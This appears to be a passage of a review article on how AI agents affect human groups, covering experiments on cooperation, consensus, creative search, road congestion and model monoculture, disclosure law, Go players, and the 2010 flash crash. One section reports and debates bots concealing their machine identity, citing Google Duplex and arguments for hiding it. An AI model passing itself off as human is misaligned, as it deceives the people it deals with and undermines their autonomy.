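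*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with 240 people, using either physical robot cars or virtual ones. Physical cars led people to communicate and reciprocate more, but steering assistance outweighed this effect. The artificiality of a computer game therefore cannot explain the result.

Steering assistance mediates a single encounter between two people, whereas in Harrell and Traeger's experiments, playing with a supposed bot lowered people's cooperation with their next partner. They proposed that people feel less empathy for a bot and that the lower empathy persists. In their second experiment, people reported less empathy for a bot before the game began, and this accounted for part of the later drop in cooperation. Because Harrell and Traeger measured empathy but did not vary it,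 something else about these people could explain the link.

Spillover can also be beneficial. Yasseri and colleagues cite experiments in which socially expressive robots improved conversation among the people in their team. They also discuss the proposed effect of norm leakage, in which habits formed with chatbots, especially flattering ones, carry over to interactions with other people. They treat it as a hypothesis because a habit that survives one encounter is not yet a social norm, which also needs shared expectations that people reinforce over many encounters.

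### Whether to disclose

If people cooperate less with an agent that is labeled as a machine, a company that wants its agent to do well has a reason to leave the label off. In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a telephone assistant that booked restaurant tables in a voice with human-sounding "ums". After public criticism, Google said the assistant would identify itself.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues make the best case for concealment. In the 2019 game, people who cooperated more also earned more, so those who mistook S++ for a person were probably better off for it. Orchestras similarly audition musicians behind a screen so that their identity can't sway the jury. But a screen makes hiring both fairer and more efficient, whereas hiding a bot puts efficiency in conflict with people's dignity and autonomy. A bot also can't ask permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot, so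 people would have to agree in advance on when machines may deceive them.

The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued in Nature Middle East (2019) that people should have a right to know whether they are dealing with a machine in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. He pointed out that the benefits of dealing with a person are hard to measure and therefore easy to lose in the pursuit of efficiency. A general rule allowing concealment is also dangerous because it protects agents built to exploit people, including fake accounts that spread propaganda, as well as agents built to cooperate.

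A general warning that a partner may be a machine could avoid both the deception and the penalty. Dvorak and colleagues found that people cooperated no less when they did not know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, even though they expected others to hand decisions to ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues' main results did not change when they told participants that partners were "intelligent machines or humans". In a networked game that Tsvetkova and colleagues review, people knew that some players were bots but not which ones, and those with a bot as a neighbour cooperated slightly more. People may give an unknown partner the benefit of the doubt, and they might stop doing so if most of their partners turned out to be machines.

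Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know, by the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, or to some systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. Under the timetable that legislators adopted in 2024, it has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act in November 2025, but the extra time it offered under Article 50 was for a separate duty to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form. A company that breaches the article risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

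California's rules are narrower. Since July 2019, the state has banned using an online bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Since January 2026, another law has required operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable user could be misled. A covert bot that only encouraged cooperation in a discussion group might break neither law.

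The EU's rule could also leave out some of the bots in this research, probably including the colouring bots, because the Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. The disclosure duty would probably apply to S++, which learns from play, and to LLM agents, which generate their own replies. Experiments that don't tell participants they are dealing with agents like these increasingly involve conditions that a company could not lawfully create in the EU.

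## What happens as the share of machines in a group grows?

Most of the experiments so far put a fixed number of machines in a group. If the effects of machines added up, researchers could work out the results for any mix from a group with no machines and a group made up mostly of machines. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do by varying the share of LLM agents in groups that had to agree on how to describe a picture.

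### Describing the same shape forty times

Each group had 24 members and played 40 rounds. In every round, the software paired the members at random and showed everyone the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. Both members of a pair described it in one English sentence. They then saw each other's sentence, with a score for how similar the two were. Higher scores earned more money, but nobody told the members which description to use. One person might see a sitting rabbit and another a kettle. A group that ends up with a shared description has formed a convention.

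The participants came from Chinese universities. They knew that any partner might be an AI, but not how many agents there were. The agents ran on a version of Alibaba's Qwen LLM that can interpret images.

A group's consensus strength is the average similarity score across all pairs of its members' sentences in the last round. A small language model converted each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and software compared the lists, giving identical sentences a score of 1. Groups of people alone scored 0.695. Groups with three agents (12.5%) scored 8.0% higher, but groups with eight (33.3%) scored 23.1% lower and groups with twelve (50%) scored 14.5% lower. With 18 agents (75%), consensus recovered to 0.725.

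### A straight line and two camps

Suppose each extra agent changed consensus by the same amount. Consensus would then climb in a straight line from 0.695 with no agents to 0.725 at 75%. A group that is one-third agents would be 33.3/75 of the way along, at

0.695 + (33.3/75) × (0.725 − 0.695) ≈ 0.71.

The observed value was 0.534, so someone who knew only the two ends would have missed the fall entirely.

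That is good evidence against simple addition, but the dip alone doesn't show that people and agents affected one another. Consensus strength is an average over pairs, so it falls whenever a group contains two subgroups that talk differently. Even if people and agents never adapted to each other, pairs of the same kind could score 0.70 and mixed pairs 0.34. In a group of 16 people and eight agents, 128 of the 276 pairs are mixed, so the average would be 0.53. The 0.34 is a guess chosen to fit this one group, so this explanation needs to be tested on the other groups.

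| Agents among 24 members | Observed consensus | Straight line | Two camps that never adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.751 | 0.700 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.534 | 0.708 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 0.594 | 0.715 | 0.51 |
| 18 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.56 |

The real groups with 3, 12 and 18 agents agreed more than two separate camps would have. Their members must have adapted to one another, more so when one side heavily outnumbered the other. The high agreement on either side of the dip therefore needs more explanation than the dip.

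The experiment's main weakness is its size. The five conditions had 24, 21, 16, 12 and 6 people, just enough for one group each. Groups in such games can settle on different conventions by luck, so the 8% gain with three agents may be due to chance. The reported P-values can't rule this out, because members who copied each other for 40 rounds are not independent observations. The fall at one-third is better supported. Chen and colleagues ran two more groups with eight of the same agents under altered instructions, and neither did significantly better.

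### Why the agents pulled people toward them

All the agents were copies of one model, so their first descriptions, written before anyone had met a partner, were much more alike than people's. In the first 20 rounds, people borrowed more from their partners' sentences than agents did. In groups with at least eight agents, people's descriptions also shifted toward the agents' first descriptions significantly more than the agents' shifted toward people's first descriptions. In groups with only three agents, the agents seem to have shifted more, but the sample was too small to be sure.

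How often people meet an agent probably matters too. A person in the group with three agents met one in about 13% of rounds, so the agents' wording had little chance to spread. With eight agents, the figure was 35%, which is enough to keep a rival description in use but not enough for everyone to adopt it. With 18, it was 78%, and matching the agents was the obvious way to earn money.

Chen and colleagues also changed how the eight agents behaved. They divided the agents' influence on the group's ideas by their influence on its words, so a low ratio means that the agents mostly supplied vocabulary.

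| Eight agents | Consensus | Influence on ideas relative to words |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.534 | 0.60 |
| Told to imitate their partners | not significantly different | 0.34 |
| Told to keep their own wording | 9.6% lower | 1.30 |
| Weaker model, standard instructions | 0.725 | 0.46 |

Stubborn agents thus had more influence over the ideas but left the group more divided. The most surprising result is in the last row, where eight agents built on a smaller Qwen model left the group in about as much agreement as 18 of the stronger ones. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that the smaller model couldn't keep its wording steady from round to round, so people had nothing fixed to move toward and converged on each other instead. A designer who tested each model on its own would probably have picked the stronger one, even though it split the group.

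### Rabbits and triangles

The groups with three and 18 agents agreed about equally well, but on very different descriptions. Typical words were "rabbit" and "sit" with three agents, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" with 18. Chen and colleagues had another LLM rate from 0 to 1 how much the final descriptions compared the figure to something in the real world. The average was 0.80 with three agents and 0.05 with 18. With 18 agents, no descriptions had the figure doing something. Two other models, used as a check, rated the descriptions the same way.

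"A sitting rabbit" is probably easier to remember and to teach a newcomer than a list of shapes, though the experiment included no newcomers. People in the group with 18 agents also agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three agents, but they had adopted it anyway, perhaps because they were rewarded for doing so.

After the game, participants reviewed nine of their exchanges, guessed whether each partner was a person or an AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's sentence. They were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, when they thought the partner was an AI. This gap may reflect the machine penalty, or people may tend to guess "AI" when they dislike a sentence. The gap reversed in the group with 18 agents, but that group included only six people.

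The experiment used one tangram and one family of models. The participants were at Chinese universities and wrote in English, which may have made them more likely to borrow an agent's fluent phrasing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the shares of agents at which a group splits or recovers would probably differ with another model. They also did not test a group made up only of agents.

### Mixed groups at creative work

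Variety hinders groups in the description game, where the aim is to agree, but it helps in some other tasks. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* describes a trade-off between exploring for new solutions and exploiting the best one found so far, and notes that diverse groups tend to do better on hard problems until their differences start to cause friction.

In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) compared three networks of story writers: one of people, one of GPT-4o agents and one of both. The writers occupied positions on a five-by-five grid. In each of 25 rounds, they each picked a story from a neighbouring position, elaborated on it and passed it on. Every network began with the same story, in which John can't find his key and then hears his cat playing with it behind the locked door.

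Readers who didn't know who wrote each story rated the stories from 1 to 5. The AI network averaged 3.57, the human network 2.48 and the mixed one 2.33. The midpoint between the AI and human averages is about 3.0, so mixing lowered quality on average, although the mixed network's ratings rose over time and the human network's did not. The mixed network did better on diversity, which Shiiku and colleagues measured by how little the stories' wording overlapped. The AI network started out the most diverse but drifted toward stories about dreams and the cosmos, while the mixed network became steadily more diverse and ended more diverse than the AI network.

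Diversity here is again an average over pairs, so two camps would raise it even if nobody wrote anything more original. The styles did blend somewhat, since people in the mixed network wrote stories that fell between the two pure styles. But Shiiku and colleagues seem to have run only one human network and one mixed one. *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity* reports a similar but larger experiment, with 1,363 people and 7,865 AI bots. Its mixed networks combined high creativity with the most diversity, and people wrote more varied stories among agents than among other people.

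*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) used a puzzle with a right answer, which avoids the problem of judging creativity. Players tried to guess a hidden word, such as "compass", and after each guess received a score for how close in meaning it was, with about 202 for the exact word. After ten guesses, a new player took over and saw only the best guess so far, and each chain of players ran for ten rounds. In the mixed chains, each round went at random to a person or to an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the people weren't told about the agents.

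The mixed chains' best guess in each round averaged 87.8, significantly higher than in the human chains and well above the Gemini chains' 65.3. Performance therefore did not change linearly with the share of machines. The human chains caught up in the last two rounds, so the mixed chains seem to have found good guesses sooner but not to have ended with better ones.

Without people, agents nearly always guessed words close to the best guess so far, even when that guess was poor. In the "compass" puzzle, for example, their guesses clustered around musical instruments. People were more willing to try a distant word when the clue was weak, which gave the next agent a better place to start. People scored about the same in mixed chains as in human-only ones, but agents scored much higher in mixed chains than in agent-only ones, so the gain came mostly from the agents' rounds.

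Chains that mixed Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 averaged 72.8, better than either model alone but much worse than the mix with people. Making the agents' choices more random helped in the colouring game, where there are only three colours, but not in the word game, where a random word is almost certainly a bad guess. The mixed groups in both the word game and the story game were about half people and half machines, so the results don't show whether a few people would have been enough.

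Opinions may behave differently. Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, had people and agents in similar grids rewrite statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. The mixed grid ended at 0.20 on their index of polarisation, compared with 0.45 for the human grid and an average of 0.36 for grids of agents. The mixed grid became less polarised because the statements denying a link died out. Gaubert and colleagues ran the human and mixed grids only once each, so the study demonstrates a method more than it establishes a finding.

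### What people learned from Go programs

People who adapt to machines in an experiment may go back to their old habits once the machines are gone. The longest record of people learning from machines comes from the board game Go, where the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the best available move.

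The quality of play had hardly changed for 66 years, and then it rose sharply. Players also left known sequences of moves earlier in the game. They could have simply memorised the machines' openings, but Shin and colleagues found several signs that they had learned more than that:

- Moves that differed from the program's choice improved too.
- Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, when almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before.
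- Players responded better after an opponent departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would be no use.

A natural experiment makes it less likely that something else changed in 2016 and 2017. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, describe a study of Korean players who had no access to the new programs while serving in the army. These players didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

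In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) measured how much the distribution of the first two moves shifted from year to year across 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024. The rate of change spiked in 2018 but soon returned to its level before AlphaGo, and no new family of openings appeared. The change in the 1930s was much larger.

Beheim and Shin and colleagues mostly measure different things, since players can begin with a familiar pair of moves and still play the next fifty better. The first moves may also have needed little correction, because programs that trained without any human games arrived at many of the openings people already used. Neither dataset can show what players would retain without the programs, because professionals still train with them.

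### When the machine leaves

Experiments can compare groups with and without a machine. Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, set up chains of eight players. Each player saw the previous player's route through a small network, where every step won or lost points, and then chose their own. People tend to avoid routes that begin with a big loss, even when the loss leads to bigger gains. In half of the chains, an algorithm with the opposite tendency took the second position. The players did not know which of their predecessors were algorithms.

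On networks where avoiding losses was a mistake, the player right after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than the same player in an all-human chain. The next player gained about 13 points, which was not statistically significant, and the effect was gone after that. People copied fewer of the algorithm's moves than of a human solution that scored the same. They couldn't tell which solutions came from the algorithm, so they must have been reacting to the moves themselves. They also copied human solutions less when these included big losses. As each person followed their own habits, the algorithm's contribution gradually disappeared.

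A later experiment on a similar task had a better result. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations*, created 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the first eight players were machines that had learned the best strategy, which was to accept three small losses to reach a much richer part of the network. Only one of the 600 players in the all-human populations discovered this strategy. In nine of the 15 populations that started with machines, people were still using it in the last generation.

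The two experiments differed in how people learned and in how well the machines performed. In 2022, players saw one solution from one predecessor, and the algorithm had been tuned to perform only about as well as a person. In 2025, players saw the average scores of five predecessors, chose one, and watched four of that predecessor's solutions. The machines' scores were plainly better, and 90% of second-generation players chose to learn from a machine. When the researchers simulated the process with learners who copied a predecessor at random, the machines' contribution no longer lasted.

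The strategy also had to be too hard for people to find themselves but easy enough to pass on. In pilot tests, people found simple strategies without help and failed to learn ones that needed long, exact sequences. Many players in the final version could explain the strategy in writing, so they were doing more than copying moves.

Machines made up three-eighths of the first generation in these populations and none of the later ones, but by the last generation, every player's line of teachers led back to a machine. The current share of machines in a group can therefore be a poor guide to how much machines have shaped its members' behavior.

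## What happens when people share scarce capacity with many similar agents?

Copies of one model tend to make similar choices, which can help a group that has to agree on a description. It hurts a group choosing among roads or wireless channels, because each option becomes less useful as more members choose it, so they do best by spreading out. Game theorists call this a congestion game. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, studied one with groups of LLM agents, groups of people and mixed groups.

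### Two roads

Every simulated morning, *N* commuters each choose one of two identical roads. Driving a road with *n* commuters on it takes 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes, which is about 20 minutes when the road is nearly empty, 60 when it carries half the commuters and 100 when it carries all of them.

If a share *p* of the commuters takes one road, they each spend 20 + 80*p* minutes, and everyone else spends 20 + 80(1 − *p*). The average is therefore

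*p*(20 + 80*p*) + (1 − *p*)(20 + 80(1 − *p*)) = 20 + 80[*p*² + (1 − *p*)²] = 60 + 160(*p* − ½)².

The last step uses the identity *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = ½ + 2(*p* − ½)². The average is lowest, at 60 minutes, when commuters split evenly, and it rises with the square of the distance from an even split. A 60:40 split adds 1.6 minutes, and a 90:10 split adds 25.6.

An even split is also a Nash equilibrium. With 25 of 50 commuters on each road, anyone who switches becomes the 26th driver on the other road and takes 61.6 minutes instead of 60. Commuters can get close to this result without a plan, since 50 commuters who each tossed a coin would average 60.8 minutes.

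### One sentence of warning

Ezaki and colleagues first ran the game with 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. Each agent knew the rules, its own road and travel time on the last five days, and that day's traffic broadcast. The prompt asked it to think about how other drivers might react to the same information. There were four versions of the broadcast, and each had ten runs of 60 days:

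| Daily broadcast | Agents taking yesterday's emptier road | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96 min |
| Yesterday's travel time on both roads | 69% | 71 min |
| Tip naming the less crowded road | 54% | 64 min |
| The same tip, plus a warning | 4% | 95 min |

The ideal figure in the middle column is 50%. Without a broadcast, nearly all the agents avoided the road that had been jammed the day before and jammed the other one. In one run, 29 agents were on the slower road and 21 on the other. All 29 then switched while 19 of the 21 stayed, which put 48 on the same road. The crowd then moved back and forth between the roads.

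With the tip alone, about half the agents took the road it named, and on average they did only a few minutes worse than they would have by tossing coins. The warning added one sentence telling agents that many drivers were expected to see the tip and switch, so the road might become congested. Almost every agent then avoided that road, apparently because it expected the others to go there. In one run, 89% of the reasons the agents gave mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, though a model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice. The road stayed empty, and the next day's broadcast named it again.

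In a 47:3 split, the 47 agents on the crowded road each take 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. If one of them switched and nobody else moved, the other road would have four drivers and take 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes. Since any one of the 47 could save 68.8 minutes by switching alone, the split is not a Nash equilibrium. By contrast, nobody in the stuck groups in the colouring game could gain by moving alone.

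None of the ten groups of agents escaped the crowding, even when Ezaki and colleagues ran them for another 40 days. Agents switched roads after only 3% of slow days, and the few that reached the empty road went back to the crowded one the next day.

The jam did depend on the daily message. In five further runs, Ezaki and colleagues replaced the tip and warning with plain travel times after 30 days. Nearly all the agents took the empty road, so the first day after the change was as slow as before, but the average travel time soon settled at around 70 minutes.

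### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues then recruited 240 people online to play in 12 groups of 20 for 40 days, with a bonus of up to £2 for shorter journeys. The six groups that saw the travel times averaged 62.0 minutes, and the six that saw the tip and the warning averaged 61.8. Choosing by coin toss would give a group of this size an average of 62.0 minutes, while GPT groups of the same size took 73 and 96 minutes.

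People did not choose at random, however. Some nearly always took the road the tip named, others nearly always avoided it, and most kept the same habits throughout the game. These opposite habits roughly cancelled out, so on average 51% took the emptier road. Of 100 GPT agents that received the warning, 98 took the emptier road on fewer than one day in ten. Variety among people probably helped keep the roads balanced, although the experiment did not test this separately.

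In the main experiment, another 240 people shared the roads with GPT agents in 24 groups of 20, all with the tip and warning. Eight groups had five agents, eight had ten and eight had 15. The people knew that some players were AI but not how many. For comparison, the table also includes the all-human and all-agent groups, which Ezaki and colleagues ran separately.

| Agents among 20 | Whole group | People | Agents | People taking the emptier road |
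|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 min | 61.8 min | – | 51% |
| 5 | 61.3 min | 61.3 min | 61.2 min | 65% |
| 10 | 61.9 min | 57.2 min | 66.5 min | 83% |
| 15 | 71.0 min | 43.5 min | 80.2 min | 91% |
| 20 | 96 min | – | 96 min | – |

The agents kept avoiding the road in the tip, and people learned to take it. In groups with 15 agents, the share of people who did so rose from 62% in the first few days to 95% in the last ten. They seem to have learned this without knowing much about the other players. When asked afterwards what percentage of their group was AI, people guessed 63%, 67% and 69% on average in groups where the true figures were 25%, 50% and 75%. Trial and error would have been enough, and people did switch roads more often after slow days (73%) than after fast ones (22%).

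The average for the groups with 15 agents is

(15 × 80.2 + 5 × 43.5) / 20 = 71.0 minutes.

There was a gap of about 37 minutes between the agents and the people. In each of the eight groups, the agents averaged at least 78 minutes and the people at most 50. The group average looks good compared with the 96 minutes of an all-agent group, but it doesn't show this gap.

People could hardly have reduced the average journey time further. When all 15 agents take one road, their journey takes 80 minutes. The best the five people can do is take the other road, which takes them 40 minutes and brings the group's average to 70. Each person who moved to the empty road also shortened the agents' journeys slightly, so self-interest helped the group, the opposite of what happens in a social dilemma.

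### Who pays for the jam

Time lost in traffic might matter to the person an agent works for, even though it has no effect on the agent. If each agent chose the route for a passenger, the 15 people who had delegated the choice would spend about 37 minutes longer on the road than the five who had not. Ezaki and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis about real use, since their game had no passengers.

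The burden can also fall on human drivers. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of traffic in Ingolstadt, Germany, in which 40% of human drivers were replaced with driverless cars that learned by trial and error to shorten their own journeys. The driverless cars ended up with shorter journeys than the remaining human drivers, whose journeys took 1.7% longer than before.

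Psarou and colleagues then penalised each driverless car for the delay it caused others, which they measured by rerunning the day's traffic without that car. The increase for the other vehicles fell to 1.1%, and the driverless cars' own journeys also got shorter. A heavier penalty helped human drivers more but slowed the system as a whole.

The two studies differ in who could adapt. Psarou and colleagues stopped the simulated human drivers from learning once the driverless cars arrived, so only the machines could adjust. In the two-road game, people adjusted and the agents barely did. The side that adapted less did worse in both studies. An experiment in which both sides learn would show whether this is a general rule.

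### How far the result reaches

The other two companies' models did not produce the full jam. Ezaki and colleagues ran the game with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in both the warning cut the share of agents taking the emptier road from about a quarter to 13%. Neither model met the criterion for locking onto one road, which required a persistent majority and little switching, although three of the five Claude groups came very close. The warning added only three minutes to travel time for Claude and five for Gemini, partly because trips were already slow with the tip alone, at about 86 and 79 minutes.

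Turning on reasoning helped GPT-5.4 mini. Its groups took 70 to 75 minutes with the warning and never locked onto one road. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, locked onto one road in all ten runs at its default reasoning setting, including the five without the warning. Its groups averaged about 90 minutes with or without it. More reasoning therefore doesn't reliably fix the problem, and in some models the warning itself can cause it.

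The 24 mixed groups used only GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, and only the broadcast with the warning. They don't show how people would fare among agents built on Claude or Gemini. The agents' prompt also asked them to think about other drivers' reactions, while the people's instructions did not, which could explain part of the difference between people and agents.

The sessions were not perfectly comparable either. Ezaki and colleagues filled the groups that needed the most people first, so the number of agents in a group was linked to when its members arrived. They also ran six of the 24 groups on later days, after seeing earlier results. The imbalance between the roads grew with the number of agents in all eight sets of three groups (P = 0.004). This P value assumes independent sets, but some shared a recruitment session. When Ezaki and colleagues treated sets recruited together as single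 units, P rose to 0.06, the lowest value this version of the test can give. Arrival times still seem unlikely to explain the gap of at least 30 minutes between people and agents in every group with 15 agents.

### Why similar choices cost so much

The cost depends on how strongly the members' choices are correlated. Suppose each commuter is equally likely to take either road, and let *ρ* be the correlation between any two commuters' choices. It is 0 if they choose independently and 1 if they always choose the same road. The formula for the average travel time then becomes

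60 + (40/*N*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

With 50 commuters, this gives 60.8 minutes when *ρ* is 0, 64.7 when it is 0.1 and 100 when it is 1. Even a weak correlation matters in a large group because it applies to every pair of members.

Using the same model for every agent does not by itself make their choices correlated. Mori and Johnson (2026) point out in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* that agents can safely follow the same random rule as long as each makes its own draw. Problems arise when agents reason in similar ways from the same history. In the paper's experiment, three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for only one or two. Random choices matched to the capacity would have overloaded it in 26% to 31% of rounds. Groups built on smaller models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds and groups built on larger models in 72.5%, though other settings also differed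 between these runs.

In algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits the formal analysis to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user and still leave everyone worse off than independent, noisier judgments would. For example, if every employer in a town screens applicants with the same program, someone it underrates is rejected everywhere. If each employer judged for itself, one of them might rate that person more accurately.

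LLM agents often make the same choice even when they have a reason to differ. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 301 people and 16 language models to name things such as a city, a colour or a flower. Some only had to give a valid answer, some were rewarded for matching a partner, and some were rewarded for differing from one. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

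| Partners | No incentive | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The models responded to the incentives, and their written reasoning often mentioned the need for an obscure answer when the goal was to differ. But two copies often settled on the same obscure answer, whereas independent random choices from a long list of cities would almost never match. When Ballestero and colleagues told the models to write out a long list and pick from it at random, they matched less often. Raising the randomness of the models' output also helped them differ but made them worse at matching when that was the goal.

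The problem varies a lot between models. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in games that two copies played once without communicating. When the goal was to choose differently, copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B made the same choice 93% of the time, and copies of DeepSeek-R1 only 11%. Several smaller models got close to the worst possible result in these games. Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did much better, and came close to the best possible joint result in several kinds of game. Because of the cost, the researchers did not test those two in games with four to six players, where the smaller models did much worse as the number of options grew. A model whose copies can choose differently in pairs may still fail in a group of 50.

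### Would a mixture of models help?

Pairs of different models matched less often than copies in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, so using several companies' models might help, but how much depends on how different the models are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

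Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the firms had ranked them independently at random. Some of the 20% were presumably weak candidates whom any competent employer would have rejected, so the gap reflects agreement among the models, not just shared errors.

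How much agreement is too much can change drastically with the baseline a researcher chooses, as *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows. For instance, some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated test-takers will share mistakes more often than chance predicts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. But two forecasters who answered "50%" every time would have perfectly correlated errors, because they would make the same error on every question. Ballestero and colleagues' comparison with people is more informative, since it shows how much a human population would have agreed on the same task.

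Evidence so far suggests that mixing models may not prevent crowding. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market in which 50 LLM agents chose among 20 haulage companies with limited daily capacity. On the first day, up to 76% of the agents' requests went to the same company, and agents built on GPT, Claude and Gemini all had the same favourite. Splitting the agents among the three models made no clear difference. Mixing probably helps when models prefer different options, as they may when naming cities, but does little when they all prefer the same one.

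*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) had seven agents, most of them built on different very small language models, compete for limited capacity. When there was room for fewer than half of them, varied groups overloaded the capacity more often than the simplest group, whose members tossed independent coins weighted to match the capacity. Identical models that learned from experience did worst, so the results support independent choices more than identical models. With plenty of capacity, the varied groups that also learned did best.

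Financial markets raise the same problem, because automated traders may all sell at once. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) finds that making automated rules less alike reduced market-wide selling in a model of automated wealth management, while using different AI providers did not.

### Changing what the agents see

Another way to make similar agents act differently is to give them different information. In the two-road game, Ezaki and colleagues sent the tip and warning to only some of the agents and gave the rest yesterday's travel times. In groups of 20, the average trip took 71 minutes with no warned agents, 65 with five, 69 with ten, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20. Warning a quarter of the agents was therefore better than warning none, but warning all of them was much worse.

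This works because the two messages push agents in opposite directions. About 70% of the agents that see travel times take the emptier road, which is too many, while only about 4% of the warned agents do. If 30% of the group receives the warning and each kind of agent keeps to its habits, the share taking the emptier road is

0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4% ≈ 50%.

The real groups did worse than this calculation suggests. Its prediction of about 60 minutes for a group with five warned agents is five minutes too low, mainly because it ignores changes from day to day. A planner would also have to measure how agents respond to each message before choosing the proportions, and measure again whenever the model changed.

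In the freight market, one option that treats all agents alike is to show them how much capacity is left. When the simulated platform showed each haulier's remaining capacity for the day, concentration fell by a third and the shippers' gain doubled. More information does not always help, though. In the two-road game, adding yesterday's travel times to the tip alone raised the average from 64 to 80 minutes. Showing remaining capacity may have helped because agents could see which options were still open, whereas yesterday's travel times gave everyone the same reason to move at the same time.

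## What have large mixed systems shown outside the laboratory?

Ezaki and colleagues could rerun their two-road game with five agents or none, but nobody can rerun a day on the stock market without its algorithms. Field researchers have to work from records of events that happened once, and they often have to guess which members were machines. But they can study systems with millions of members, real money and years of history. Five that researchers have examined closely are financial markets, German petrol stations, Wikipedia, Twitter and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026.

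### Trading algorithms and the flash crash

High-frequency trading algorithms buy and sell large volumes faster than any person can, and profit from small price differences before they disappear. On an ordinary day, many of them act as market makers, offering to buy and to sell at the same time. A market maker might buy a share for $9.99 and sell it for $10.01, so an investor who buys the share and immediately sells it back loses two cents. Fast algorithms generally reduce this cost. According to Tsvetkova and colleagues' 2024 review, they also usually reduce short-term volatility, though they may increase it over longer periods.

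These algorithms avoid holding much of what they trade. In the market for the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies, high-frequency traders as a group typically held no more than three or four thousand contracts. They could absorb a big sale for a few minutes, but then they had to sell too.

A very big sale arrived on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of the investigation by two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and the buy orders waiting in the E-Mini market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. The crash then unfolded in five steps:

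1. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to make up 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The company had once needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using a mixture of manual orders and algorithms that took account of price. This time it took about 20 minutes.
2. High-frequency traders and others bought the first contracts. The high-frequency traders built up a net holding of about 3,300, close to their usual limit.
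3. Between 2:41 and 2:44, they sold about 2,000 of these contracts. They also traded nearly 140,000 contracts in total, a third of the market's volume. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, and the price fell about 3%.
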